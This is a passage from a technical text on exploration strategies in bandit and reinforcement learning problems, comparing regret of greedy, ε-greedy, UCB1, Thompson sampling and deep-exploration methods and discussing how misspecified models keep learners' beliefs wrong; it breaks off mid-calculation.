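Their last result concerns greedy agents with a correct prior. If such an agent expects 0.6 from B and 0.4 from A before any pulls, as in an earlier example, the probability that it never tries A is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. B's expected advantage over A starts at 0.2, and learning does not change its average over all runs. In runs where the agent eventually tries A, this advantage has fallen to zero or below by then. In the other runs it is at most 1, so those runs must make up at least a fifth of the total. The result holds even if the prior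 links the two arms. However, in some of the runs where the agent never tries A, B is the better arm and the agent loses nothing.

### Regret over short and long runs

The table compares the expected regret of three rules for two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. The first two columns are minimums. The UCB1 figures are approximate. They come from solving for the numbers of pulls at which the two arms' indices are equal, assuming each arm's observed average reward equals its true value.

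| Rounds | Greedy | ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 42,500 | 10,000 | 131 |

A constant ε is a reasonable choice for 1,000 rounds but a poor one for a million. UCB1 pulls B about 130 times in the first 1,000 rounds, but only about 525 times in the next 999,000.

Auer and colleagues cite a lower limit on regret that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. For these two arms, this means the regret of any rule that performs well across all such problems must eventually grow at least as fast as 2.3 ln n, which is about 32 at a million rounds. Thompson sampling and some refinements of UCB1 achieve this growth rate.

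The advantage of exploring can disappear over short runs, as it did in Chen and colleagues' 50-round comparison of greedy choice and UCB. Exploring lowers immediate reward, and a short run leaves the agent few rounds to use what it learns.

### Delayed feedback, changing rewards and wrong assumptions

**Delayed feedback.** Suppose a website has had the unlucky start and must serve 100 users before it gets any more results. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each user and shows A to about 17 of them, while ε-greedy shows A to about five. If UCB1 counts only pulls with known results, it shows B to all 100, because its indices do not change. The designer can fix this by counting each pull as soon as the agent makes it. B's average then stays at 1 while its bonus shrinks, as in the earlier table, and UCB1 returns to A in round 7. Optimistic starting values have the same weakness and need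 a similar fix.

**Changing rewards.** Suppose A pays with probability 0.2 for 10,000 rounds and then improves to 0.7, while B stays at 0.5. By the time of the change, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has pulled A about 500 times. It takes another 750 pulls, or 15,000 rounds, to bring A's overall average up to 0.5. The agent can recover much faster with the update

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

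which gives recent rewards more weight, as *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction* explains. At α = 0.1, nine pulls typically raise the estimate from 0.2 to above 0.5, which takes about 180 rounds. The disadvantage is that the estimate never settles. For an arm that pays with probability 0.7, it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

UCB1 tries a rejected arm less and less often. In this example, it pulls A about once in 300 rounds around round 10,000, and would pull it about once in 3,300 around round 100,000 if A had not improved by then. Thompson sampling also pulls A less often as its estimated probability that A is inferior rises. If rewards can change, both rules need a way to discount old data. For rewards that may follow no stable pattern, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies rules that make no statistical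 assumptions about them.

**Wrong assumptions about noise.** UCB1's guarantee covers any rewards between 0 and 1, even if the arms' rewards are related, as long as each arm's expected reward stays the same regardless of its past rewards. If the arms instead give rewards of 0 or 100 and the designer forgets to rescale the bonus, the agent can behave like a greedy one. After the unlucky start, A's index is √(2 ln n) while B's settles near 50, so A catches up only when ln n reaches 1,250, which never happens in practice. Dividing every reward by 100 solves the problem, but the designer must know the range to do this.

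Thompson sampling can become similarly overconfident if its model understates the noise ("When evidence arrives and the belief stays wrong" discusses wrong models). The random pulls of ε-greedy don't depend on a noise model, so the agent keeps trying A even when its other assumptions are wrong.

**Effect on users.** A constant ε of 0.1 gives one user in 20 the worse of two options for as long as the system runs, even long after it is clear which is better. UCB1 and Thompson sampling reduce that share over time. Some designers deliberately keep a small amount of random choice. The experiments in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) require Thompson sampling to give every arm a probability of at least 0.01. For the two arms here, this floor would lower the expected reward by 0.002 per round and produce about 100 records of the less popular arm in every 10,000, enough for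 the off-policy checks described earlier. UCB1 is deterministic, so its records are much less useful for such checks.

### When one action is informative about others

UCB1 and Thompson sampling try only actions that might be the best. If an action is certainly not the best but would show which one is, both ignore it. *Information-directed sampling*, which Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, introduced, can choose such an action. In each round it picks the probabilities π over actions that minimize

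(expected regret this round under π)² / (expected information about the best action under π).

The denominator is the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which action is best.

In one example, exactly one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A further action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the best action, so trying it once identifies the best action. With K = 100, Thompson sampling tries the ordinary actions one by one and makes 49.5 wrong choices on average. Information-directed sampling tries the revealing action once, losing about 0.97 in expected reward, and then always chooses the best action. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gained, measured in nats, is initially about 0.2 for the revealing action and 17.5 for each of the others.

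Such an action need not reveal everything at once. In another example, only one of 1,024 components produces the reward, and the agent can test mixtures of components. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates at each step, so it finds the right one in ten steps. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound algorithms test one component at a time and may need about a thousand steps.

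Information-directed sampling also gives weight to information that becomes useful only after several trials. Suppose one arm is known to yield a reward with probability 1/2, while another does so with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent gives the higher value a prior probability of at most 1/4. A single success would not make the uncertain arm look better than the known one. An agent using the knowledge gradient, which counts only information that could improve the very next choice, therefore never tries the uncertain arm. With information-directed sampling, the agent always has some probability of trying it.

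These advantages depend on a prior that correctly describes how the actions are related. The rule can also require a lot of computation when there are many actions, and Russo and Van Roy had to develop approximations for some problems. In their simulations, the rule outperformed UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling even on ordinary bandit problems, where no action has this special role.

### Which rule to use

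ε-greedy needs only an estimate for each action, so a designer can add it to almost any system, and the designer knows the probability of every random trial. Optimistic starting values are almost as simple and need no random choices, but they encourage exploration only at the start. UCB1 needs no prior, and its guarantee holds for every fixed set of reward distributions in the stated range. Thompson sampling can use prior knowledge and copes well with delayed results. Information-directed sampling is worth the extra calculation when trying some actions gives information about others.

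A greedy rule can still be the right choice if the run is short, if many arms are close to the best, or if the situations vary enough to make the agent try every arm. For a long run, the designer should check for decoys before using a greedy rule.

| Situation | Rule | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Short run, or many arms close to the best | Greedy | Simulate the full length of the run and count failures |
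| No reliable measure of uncertainty | ε-greedy | Reduce ε in long runs if rewards are stable |
| Rewards change over time | ε-greedy with constant ε and α | Accept a permanent cost and noisier estimates |
| Stable rewards with a known maximum, and a need for very simple code | Optimistic starting values | Give the starting values the weight of several pulls |
| Known reward range, prompt feedback, no trustworthy prior | UCB1 | Scale the bonus to the range and let it grow with ln n |
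| Delayed feedback, or a good model of how actions are related | Thompson sampling | Test the model, and set a minimum probability if the records must support later evaluation |
| Some actions mainly provide information about others | Information-directed sampling | Check that the assumed relations between actions are real |

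## Exploring when the payoff lies many steps away

In a bandit problem, pulling an untried arm once gives the agent some evidence about it. In longer tasks, the informative result may come only after a sequence of unfamiliar actions, and an agent that tries unfamiliar actions one at a time will almost never reach it.

### The 20-step chain

Suppose an agent has to pass through 20 positions, with two actions at each. The correct action, which varies by position, moves the agent forward. The wrong one ends the attempt and sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking the correct action at the last position and no reward otherwise. If it chooses uniformly at random, its probability of getting all 20 right in one attempt is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

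An ε-greedy agent can do far worse if each correct action carries a small penalty, because its estimates are then higher for the wrong actions. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the correct action with probability 0.05 at each position and succeeds about once in 10²⁶ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, a success would take more than three billion years on average.

Yet the chain is easy for an agent that remembers which actions moved it forward. It repeats them until it reaches the first position it has not solved, then guesses. Half of its first guesses are wrong, so it fails an average of ten times before it succeeds, and at most 20 times.

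In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this kind of behavior *deep exploration*. The agent takes an action both for what it will learn immediately and to reach a situation where it can learn more.

Their test problem, Deep Sea, is a grid of N × N squares. The agent starts at the top left, moves down one row per step and chooses each time between left and right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. Reaching the chest takes N moves to the right, which carry a total penalty of 0.01, and a single move to the left puts it out of reach for that attempt.

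A greedy agent avoids the chest because the chest's expected value is 0 and moving toward it incurs a penalty. An agent that values only the information from its next step also fails. Once it has learned what both actions do in the first square, moving right there incurs a penalty and yields no new information. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside, so it keeps moving right and opens the chest within about N attempts.

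### Planning with an optimistic model

An agent can explore deeply by planning with a model in which unfamiliar actions look good. R-MAX, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, works as follows:

1. Mark every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where all later rewards are also the highest possible.
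2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps in this model. Follow it for T steps or until another action becomes known.
3. After each action, record the reward and the next state. Once the agent has tried an action K times in a state, mark it as known and use the observed results in the model.
4. Return to step 2.

In the chain, where nothing is random, K = 1 is enough. The correct first action soon has a known reward of 0, but it leads to the second position, where both actions are still unknown and the agent assumes they have the highest possible value. Planning carries that high value back to the start, so the agent accepts the reward of 0 to reach the second position. Each failed attempt rules out one of the 20 wrong actions, so the agent again fails at most 20 times.

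The guarantee holds because an agent following such a plan either collects close to the best achievable reward or has a good chance of trying an unknown action. It can't keep finding unknown actions forever, because their number is finite. A policy's settling time is the number of steps after which its average reward stays within ε of its long-run value. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best that any policy with a settling time of T can achieve. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

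The agent must always recognize which state it is in and must know the highest possible reward. In the basic version it must also know T, a requirement that Brafman and Tennenholtz later relax. They consider the result interesting mainly for tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If one early mistake can leave the agent permanently worse off, no algorithm without prior knowledge can be sure to avoid it.

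R-MAX treats an action as completely unknown until its Kth trial and as completely known afterwards. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the optimism gradually:

1. For each action in each state, calculate the average reward and the frequencies of the next states so far.
2. Treat a model as plausible if each of its average rewards is within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2n) of the observed one, and its next-state probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ) / n) in total. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step, and n is the number of trials of that action in that state, or 1 if there are none.
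3. Among all plausible models and all policies, find the pair with the highest average reward per step.
4. Follow that policy until the agent has taken some action in some state as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together (or once, if it was untried). Then return to step 1.

In step 3 the agent is optimistic about where its actions lead as well as about their rewards. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the limits allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

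With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ)),

for rewards between 0 and 1. D is the *diameter* of the task, the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, taken for the most distant pair of states. The guarantee requires a finite D, which means that the agent can recover from any mistake. "When trying the action could do harm" covers tasks in which it can't. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(DSAT), so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

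UCBVI, from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, is for tasks made up of separate attempts with a fixed number of steps, H. It adds a bonus to each action's value instead of searching through plausible models:

1. Give every untried action the value H, the highest possible total reward if each step pays at most 1.
2. Work backwards from the last step. The value of a tried action is its reward, plus the average value of the next states it has led to, plus a bonus. If this exceeds H or the action's previous value, use the smaller number.
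3. Take the highest-valued actions for one whole attempt, then update the counts and repeat.

In the simpler of two versions, the bonus after n trials is 7HL/√n, with L = ln(5SAT/δ). It resembles the UCB1 bonus for bandit problems, but here the value of the next state includes the bonuses from later steps. An action the agent has nothing left to learn from therefore still gets a high value if it leads to one the agent can learn more from.

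The other version gives smaller bonuses to actions whose next states differ little in value. Its regret is of the best possible order, √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors, when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. Azar and colleagues assume finite numbers of states and actions, a known H, and known rewards, though they say that learning the rewards would add no real difficulty.

All three guarantees describe how the time or reward lost to learning grows with the size of the task, but their constants are too large to predict performance on a small task. For 20 states, a planning horizon of 20 steps and an ε of 0.01, the R-MAX proof uses a K of about 4 × 10¹⁵. In the chain, an agent that never finds the reward stays within the UCRL2 bound with δ = 0.05 for about 4 trillion steps. Random choice would find the reward much sooner. But each extra position doubles the time that random choice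 needs, while the time allowed by the bounds grows only as a power of the chain's length. A designer can use a smaller threshold or bonus, as with K = 1 above, but the general proof no longer applies.

### Sampling one model per attempt

*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, or PSRL, extends Thompson sampling from single choices to whole attempts:

1. Start with a prior over possible Markov decision processes.
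2. Before each attempt, draw one of them at random from the current posterior.
3. Compute the best policy for the drawn process and follow it for the whole attempt.
4. Update the posterior with the results and return to step 2.

In Deep Sea, the chest contains treasure in half of the agent's draws until the agent has opened it, so the agent needs up to about twice as many attempts as an optimistic one. The agent must keep one draw for the whole attempt. If it made a new draw at every step, it would turn left with probability 1/2 each time, even after learning which action is which. It would reach a chest 20 moves away about once in a million attempts, no more often than by choosing at random.

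Strens proposed the method in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that with attempts of τ steps, its expected regret is at most of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it assumes that the prior is correct. If a particular environment has prior probability p, the agent's expected regret there can be up to 1/p times the average. The bound doesn't cover environments that the prior excludes.

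PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2 in the paper's simulations. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reports the same pattern. UCRL2 bounds the estimation error for each state and action separately, so its optimistic model can assume the most favorable error for all of them at once. Suppose the reward at each of 20 steps could plausibly be 0.05 higher than the estimate. The optimistic model adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the total, although independent errors of that size typically add up to only 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. The agent then spends time on plans that are very unlikely to be as good as the model predicts. Joint bounds would be tighter, but finding the best policy within them may take too much computation.

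### What changes with a neural network

These algorithms keep separate statistics for every state and action. That is impractical when the state is an image, because the agent rarely sees the same image twice. A neural network solves this by generalizing, but its estimate for an untried action then depends on what the agent has learned about other actions.

As a result, training can remove optimism about an action the agent has never tried. Suppose a simple model estimates the value of each of ten actions as b + w_i, where b is shared and w_i is specific to action i. The designer sets b to 1 and every w_i to 0, so all the actions look good. The agent tries the first action, receives 0 and adjusts the model by gradient descent until the estimate is 0. Gradient descent changes b and w_1 equally, so b falls to 0.5, and so do the estimates for the nine untried actions. Once nine actions have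 returned 0 and the model has been trained to fit all nine results, its estimate for the tenth is 0.1. A familiar alternative worth 0.2 is then enough to keep the agent from ever trying the tenth action. A table with a separate entry for each action would still have the tenth at 1.

An agent with a neural network therefore needs a source of optimism or uncertainty that survives training. Researchers have developed several.

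**Count-based bonuses** add an amount such as β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of earlier visits to the state and β sets the strength. Ordinary value learning then carries the bonus back to earlier steps. When the states are images, a second model estimates how common the current image is and converts the result into a "pseudocount". Osband and colleagues point out that this works well only if the second model generalizes in a way that suits the task. For example, a model whose estimates barely depend on a small key on the screen would give almost no bonus for picking it up.

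**Random network distillation**, or RND, uses a prediction error instead of a count. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first network's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar states and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

**Bootstrapped ensembles with random priors** approximate posterior sampling. *Bootstrapping* means training each network in a group, or ensemble, on its own random resample of the data. In the method of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the estimate of ensemble member k is

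Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a),

where f_k is trainable and p_k is a random network that stays fixed. Training makes the sum fit the data. Where there are no data, the fixed parts still differ, so some member is likely to overestimate an untried action. The agent picks one member at random before each attempt and follows it throughout.

**Go-Explore** keeps an archive of situations it has reached, and repeatedly restores one and explores from there. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state. In the 20-step chain, an agent that always restored its furthest position and then took a random action would need about 40 single-step trials on average, because each trial has a 1/2 chance of moving it forward. A fixed list of actions may fail when the environment is partly random, so a second phase trains a policy from the successful sequences.

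### Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge

The benchmark version of Deep Sea always has treasure in the chest. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that count-based bonuses and optimistic starting values solve it reliably, while simple strategies such as ε-greedy struggle. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of tests for learning agents, the score is the share of runs that learn the task in fewer than the 2ᴺ attempts expected from random exploration. Of the agents tested there, only the one with a bootstrapped ensemble scored well. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) found that a standard actor-critic agent, which trains a policy alongside its value estimates, could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 attempts. With the paper's own method, which makes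 the agent seek uncertainty, the number of attempts needed grew only with the square of the depth.

By October 2026, a single network could do better than an ensemble. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, trains one network before each attempt on a mixture of real and invented transitions and keeps it fixed during the attempt. The invented transitions have random states and actions, and random rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps the agent optimistic about places it has not visited. At a depth of 20, the agent learned the task in 602 attempts on average, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors. At a depth of 50, where choosing actions at random would take about 10¹⁵ attempts, the agent took 1,925.

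Deep Sea makes this approach unusually easy because the designer can list every square and invent transitions between them. Inventing realistic states for a video game or robot would be harder. The benchmark also gives each square its own input to the network, which limits misleading generalization. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, observe that with this encoding almost any random prior is a useful sign of novelty. A good Deep Sea result shows that a method can carry uncertainty back over many steps, but not that it can recognize novelty in more complex observations.

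Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, tests both. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, compare published scores on it and two other hard games with those of their own method, GowU:

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture | Restores saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 | No |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 | Yes |
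| MEME (2022) | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 | No |
| GowU (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 | Yes |

MEME and BYOL-Hindsight also train a policy on novelty bonuses. The Go-Explore scores are for the version without game-specific knowledge.

GowU separates exploration from policy training. It runs many copies of the game in parallel, and each copy mostly repeats one randomly chosen action for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, GowU restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score, using the RND error to break ties. Exploration failed without this uncertainty signal. GowU also periodically moves a whole group of copies to the group's best state, and if every copy in a group has died, it returns the group to earlier saved states.

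GowU then trains a policy from the best sequences, starting near the end of each and gradually moving the starting point back. In the 20-step chain, it would practice the last position first, where even a random choice succeeds half the time. Mhammedi and Cohan report that this training needed far more game frames than exploration did. The trained policies succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts on three robot-hand tasks and a maze, using only camera images. During exploration, the robot-hand tasks had one extra reward, for touching the relevant object.

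The table does not compare the methods on equal terms. GowU and Go-Explore rely on restoring saved states, which a simulator can do but a physical robot generally can't, so someone training on real hardware cannot use them directly. Go-Explore also explored in a deterministic version of each game, while the game randomly repeated the other methods' actions throughout. A language model can easily restart from any point in a text, and "Keeping rare solutions reachable while training a language model" covers exploration in that setting.

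No established method works well on every task for agents that can't restore states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared several of them on tasks without rewards, measuring how much of the environment each agent reached. RND improved on an agent without a bonus in Deep Sea and in a simulated running task, but failed in a spiral maze. An ensemble with random priors did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere. Their own method, DEVOTE, reached the most states in the maze and the running task and matched the best alternative in Deep Sea. It also had the highest return on two robot-control tasks with rewards, though each result comes from only five runs.

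### Bonuses for noise

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a television that shows random images. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) traces it to prediction errors that learning cannot remove because they come from randomness in the environment.

Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss, 1 or 0, at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. If the agent receives this error as a bonus, it earns 5 from 20 steps in front of the screen, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the chain. This bonus never falls, however long the agent watches, whereas a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the same place, would fall to 0.01 after 10,000 visits.

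RND is safe from this screen because the agent soon becomes familiar with both images. It is still vulnerable to a screen of static, which almost never shows the same image twice. Mhammedi and Cohan, whose own method uses RND, acknowledge that it can keep treating random observations as novel.

One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the decrease in prediction error, instead of the error itself. Progress on the coin tosses stops once the agent predicts 0.5. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses such a bonus, which was robust to added noise in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

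Progress is also hard to measure. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* points out that a network's error can stay level or rise for a while as it learns, which would make the bonus zero or negative. The paper instead measures changes in the network's parameters, but describes this too as only a proxy for learning. A designer can test any of these bonuses by adding a source of pure noise to the simulator and checking how much time the agent spends near it.

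### Bonuses that fade too early

A bonus should shrink as the agent learns, but it can disappear before the agent has found anything. In Vashishtha's method, the invented transitions would normally have an expected weight of

(α + 1)/(α + 1 + n)

in training, where α is the strength of the prior and n is the number of real transitions. With α = 3, this weight falls to 0.0002 after 1,000 failed attempts of 20 steps each. The agent has seen many transitions by then, but they may all come from the same few squares near the start, and the optimism about the rest of the grid is almost gone.

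To prevent this, Vashishtha replaces n with a count in which a transition adds little if the network already predicted its result well. Repeated failures then barely reduce the optimism, but the first treasure reduces it quickly because the network did not predict it. In the 20-step Deep Sea runs, the agent found the treasure after 397 attempts on average and settled on the right policy about 200 attempts later. The adjustment is a practical device and is not part of the exact Bayesian calculation.

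The agent can also fail to follow a bonus that is still there. The places worth visiting keep changing as it explores, so the network that guides it has to keep changing too. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that, in a maze, a growing share of the network's units became inactive and the agent eventually stopped reaching new areas. They prevented this by regularly moving the weights of the exploration networks part of the way towards new random values. "When evidence arrives and the belief stays wrong" covers such networks in more detail.

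A designer can watch for both problems by recording the bonus at the edge of the explored region separately from the average bonus. If the bonus at the edge approaches zero while large parts of the environment remain unvisited, it has faded too early. If it stays high but the agent no longer goes to the edge, the policy is not following the bonus.

### Ensembles that agree by mistake

An ensemble encourages exploration only where its members disagree. If the agent has never received a reward, every resample of its data contains only zero rewards. All the members learn to predict zero, often for states they have not seen, and their agreement looks like certainty. When Vashishtha removed the invented transitions and only reweighted the real ones, the agent never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 attempts each.

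How much random priors help depends on their shape. During training, each ensemble member learns a correction that cancels its prior on the data. If the prior is nearly a straight line, a few observations are enough to determine it everywhere, so the correction cancels it between the observations too. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this problem with the usual random networks, whose uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between groups of data points. When they replaced these networks with random wave-like functions that vary over a chosen distance, uncertainty grew with distance from the data. Choosing the distance over which the functions vary requires some idea of how quickly values change from one state to another.

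The priors can also distort the value estimates. When a member learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, the difference between its priors at the next and current states acts like an extra random reward. DEVOTE avoids this by learning the task's value and the uncertainty in separate parts of the network, which made both estimates more accurate in a test with a known policy.

Before relying on an ensemble or another measure of uncertainty, a designer can test it by withholding part of the state space from training and comparing the uncertainty there with the uncertainty on the training data. Vashishtha ran this kind of test on variational inference, a common method, using a ring of data points around an empty center. The uncertainty was 0.07 in the center and 0.09 on the ring, so an agent guided by these estimates would have had no reason to visit the center.

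## When evidence arrives and the belief stays wrong

Trying a neglected action often enough usually corrects a false belief about it, but sometimes the belief stays wrong despite the evidence. The true model may not be among those the agent considers, the agent may be learning from other estimates that are wrong, or its neural network may have lost the ability to fit new data. More exploration alone may not fix any of these problems.

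### When every available model is wrong

An agent is *misspecified* if none of the models it considers matches the world. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) mentions an instructor who praises or criticizes students after a first performance. The comment has no effect on the second performance, but a student who did unusually badly will probably do better next time, and one who did unusually well will probably do worse. An instructor who ignores this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and every new class seems to confirm it.

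Economists use two equilibrium concepts to describe where learning can end. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993, the agent's action is best given its belief, and the belief correctly predicts the results of that action but may be wrong about other actions.

For example, suppose a central bank earns 0.5 on average with a floating exchange rate. Pegging the currency would earn it 1.25 minus the probability of a speculative attack. The true probability is 0.1, so the peg is worth 1.15. The bank believes the probability is 0.9, which would make the peg worth only 0.35. It therefore keeps the floating rate, under which no attacks occur, and never learns how likely an attack on a peg is. This simplifies an example from *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021). The bank's false model is a decoy in the earlier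 sense, and trying the peg would correct it.

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo defined in 2016, asks less of the belief. The belief has to fit the results of the agent's action only as well as any model in the agent's set can. If q is the true distribution of outcomes y under that action and p is a model's prediction, the measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)],

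which is zero when the prediction is exactly right.

In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a seller produces a quantity a, either 1 or 2, and a competitor then produces a quantity y, also 1 or 2. The seller's profit is a(4.5 − a − y). The competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller wrongly assumes that the probability of the competitor producing 2 is the same in both cases.

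| Seller's belief about the probability that the competitor produces 2 | Expected profit from producing 1 | Expected profit from producing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, learned while producing 1 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 1/3, learned while producing 2 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Both quantities are Berk–Nash equilibria, because each looks best under the belief that results from choosing it. The true profit per period is 1.83 from producing 1 and 2.33 from the other quantity, so a seller who settles on producing 1 earns 0.5 less per period.

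Occasional trials do not help this seller. If it produces 2 in 5 percent of periods, as an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would, its estimate of the probability from the pooled results is 0.65, and it still prefers to produce 1. Its preference reverses when the estimate falls below 1/2, which happens only if it produces 2 in more than half of all periods. A seller whose model allowed the competitor to react would need only a few dozen trials of each quantity.

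### Which wrong beliefs last

An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action has a higher immediate expected reward than any other action under every belief that gives weight only to the best-fitting models. The seller's low output meets this condition because a single model, the one with probability 2/3, fits its results best.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that uniformly strict equilibria are exactly the ones with a strong form of stability. If the agent's initial belief is concentrated closely enough on models that fit the equilibrium action's results nearly as well as possible, the agent settles on that action with probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds for any discount factor below 1, so even a patient agent stops experimenting, because it is nearly certain of its models and expects to learn little from a trial. The proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, and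 an agent that acts optimally given its prior.

A stronger result holds for an agent that, like the seller, thinks its actions do not affect the outcomes. From any prior that covers the agent's whole set of models, learning has a positive probability of ending at each uniformly strict equilibrium. Changing the weights in the seller's prior therefore can't rule out the worse quantity.

If an equilibrium is not uniformly strict, the agent may never settle. In a third example, a monopolist chooses a whole-number price from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are evenly spread between 3 and 7, but the monopolist considers only two possible ranges, 0 to 8 and 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The lower range implies that 3/8 would buy and the higher range implies 5/8, so the two fit equally badly. The best price is 4 under the lower range and 5 under the higher one.

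Each sale multiplies the odds in favor of the higher range by 5/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/5. Sales and refusals are equally likely, so the odds rise and fall at random until a run of refusals makes the monopolist lower the price. No other price is an equilibrium either, and the monopolist keeps changing its price forever.

### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling explores for as long as the agent is uncertain, but a misspecified agent can become certain of something false. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens with two arms and two models, ν and γ, when rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1. If arm i has a true average of g_i, each pull changes the log odds in favor of ν by an average of

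Δ_i = (ν_i − γ_i) × [g_i − (ν_i + γ_i)/2].

This is positive if ν's prediction for the arm is closer to the truth than γ's.

If the same arm is best under both models, the agent always pulls it, and its regret per round is either zero or the full gap between the arms. If the best arm differs between the models, there are three possible outcomes, apart from borderline cases where Δ_i is zero. In the table, the true averages are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. A is the best arm under ν, and B is the best arm under γ.

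| Case | ν's averages for A and B | γ's averages for A and B | Belief in the long run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | Certainty about ν or about γ | 0 or 0.2 |
| Uniform dominance | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Certainty about γ | 0.2 |
| Self-defeating | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 1.0 | Never settles | 0.1 |

In the self-confirming case, pulls of A favor ν and pulls of B favor γ. Early luck determines which model the agent settles on, and the agent draws the other model less and less often until exploration stops. Because these numbers are symmetric, half of all runs end on the worse arm when the prior weights are equal.

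Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever arm the agent pulls. Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for this case, which holds only if the better-fitting model recommends the better arm. In the table, γ predicts both arms more accurately but ranks them in the wrong order.

In the self-defeating case, each model is too optimistic about the arm it recommends. When the agent trusts ν, it pulls A, and the disappointing results shift its trust to γ. It then pulls B, and those results shift its trust back to ν. On average, a pull of A lowers the log odds of ν over γ by 0.12, and a pull of B raises them by 0.12. These changes have to cancel in the long run, so the agent pulls each arm half the time. Similarly, a firm that underestimates its customers' sensitivity to price can switch between two prices forever.

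Regret therefore grows linearly with time whenever the agent settles on the wrong arm or never settles, and Thompson sampling's usual logarithmic guarantee does not apply. With more than two models, Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one model or waver among a few. An agent that estimated the two averages separately would avoid all these outcomes, since its set of models would include 0.7 and 0.5, but it would learn nothing about one arm from pulling the other.

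### Errors that pass from one estimate to another

Learning from an estimate of the next state's value, as the hallway robot did, is called *bootstrapping*. The resampling used for ensembles has the same name but is a different method.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with a true value of 10, which the agent estimates at 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learning target is

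0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8,

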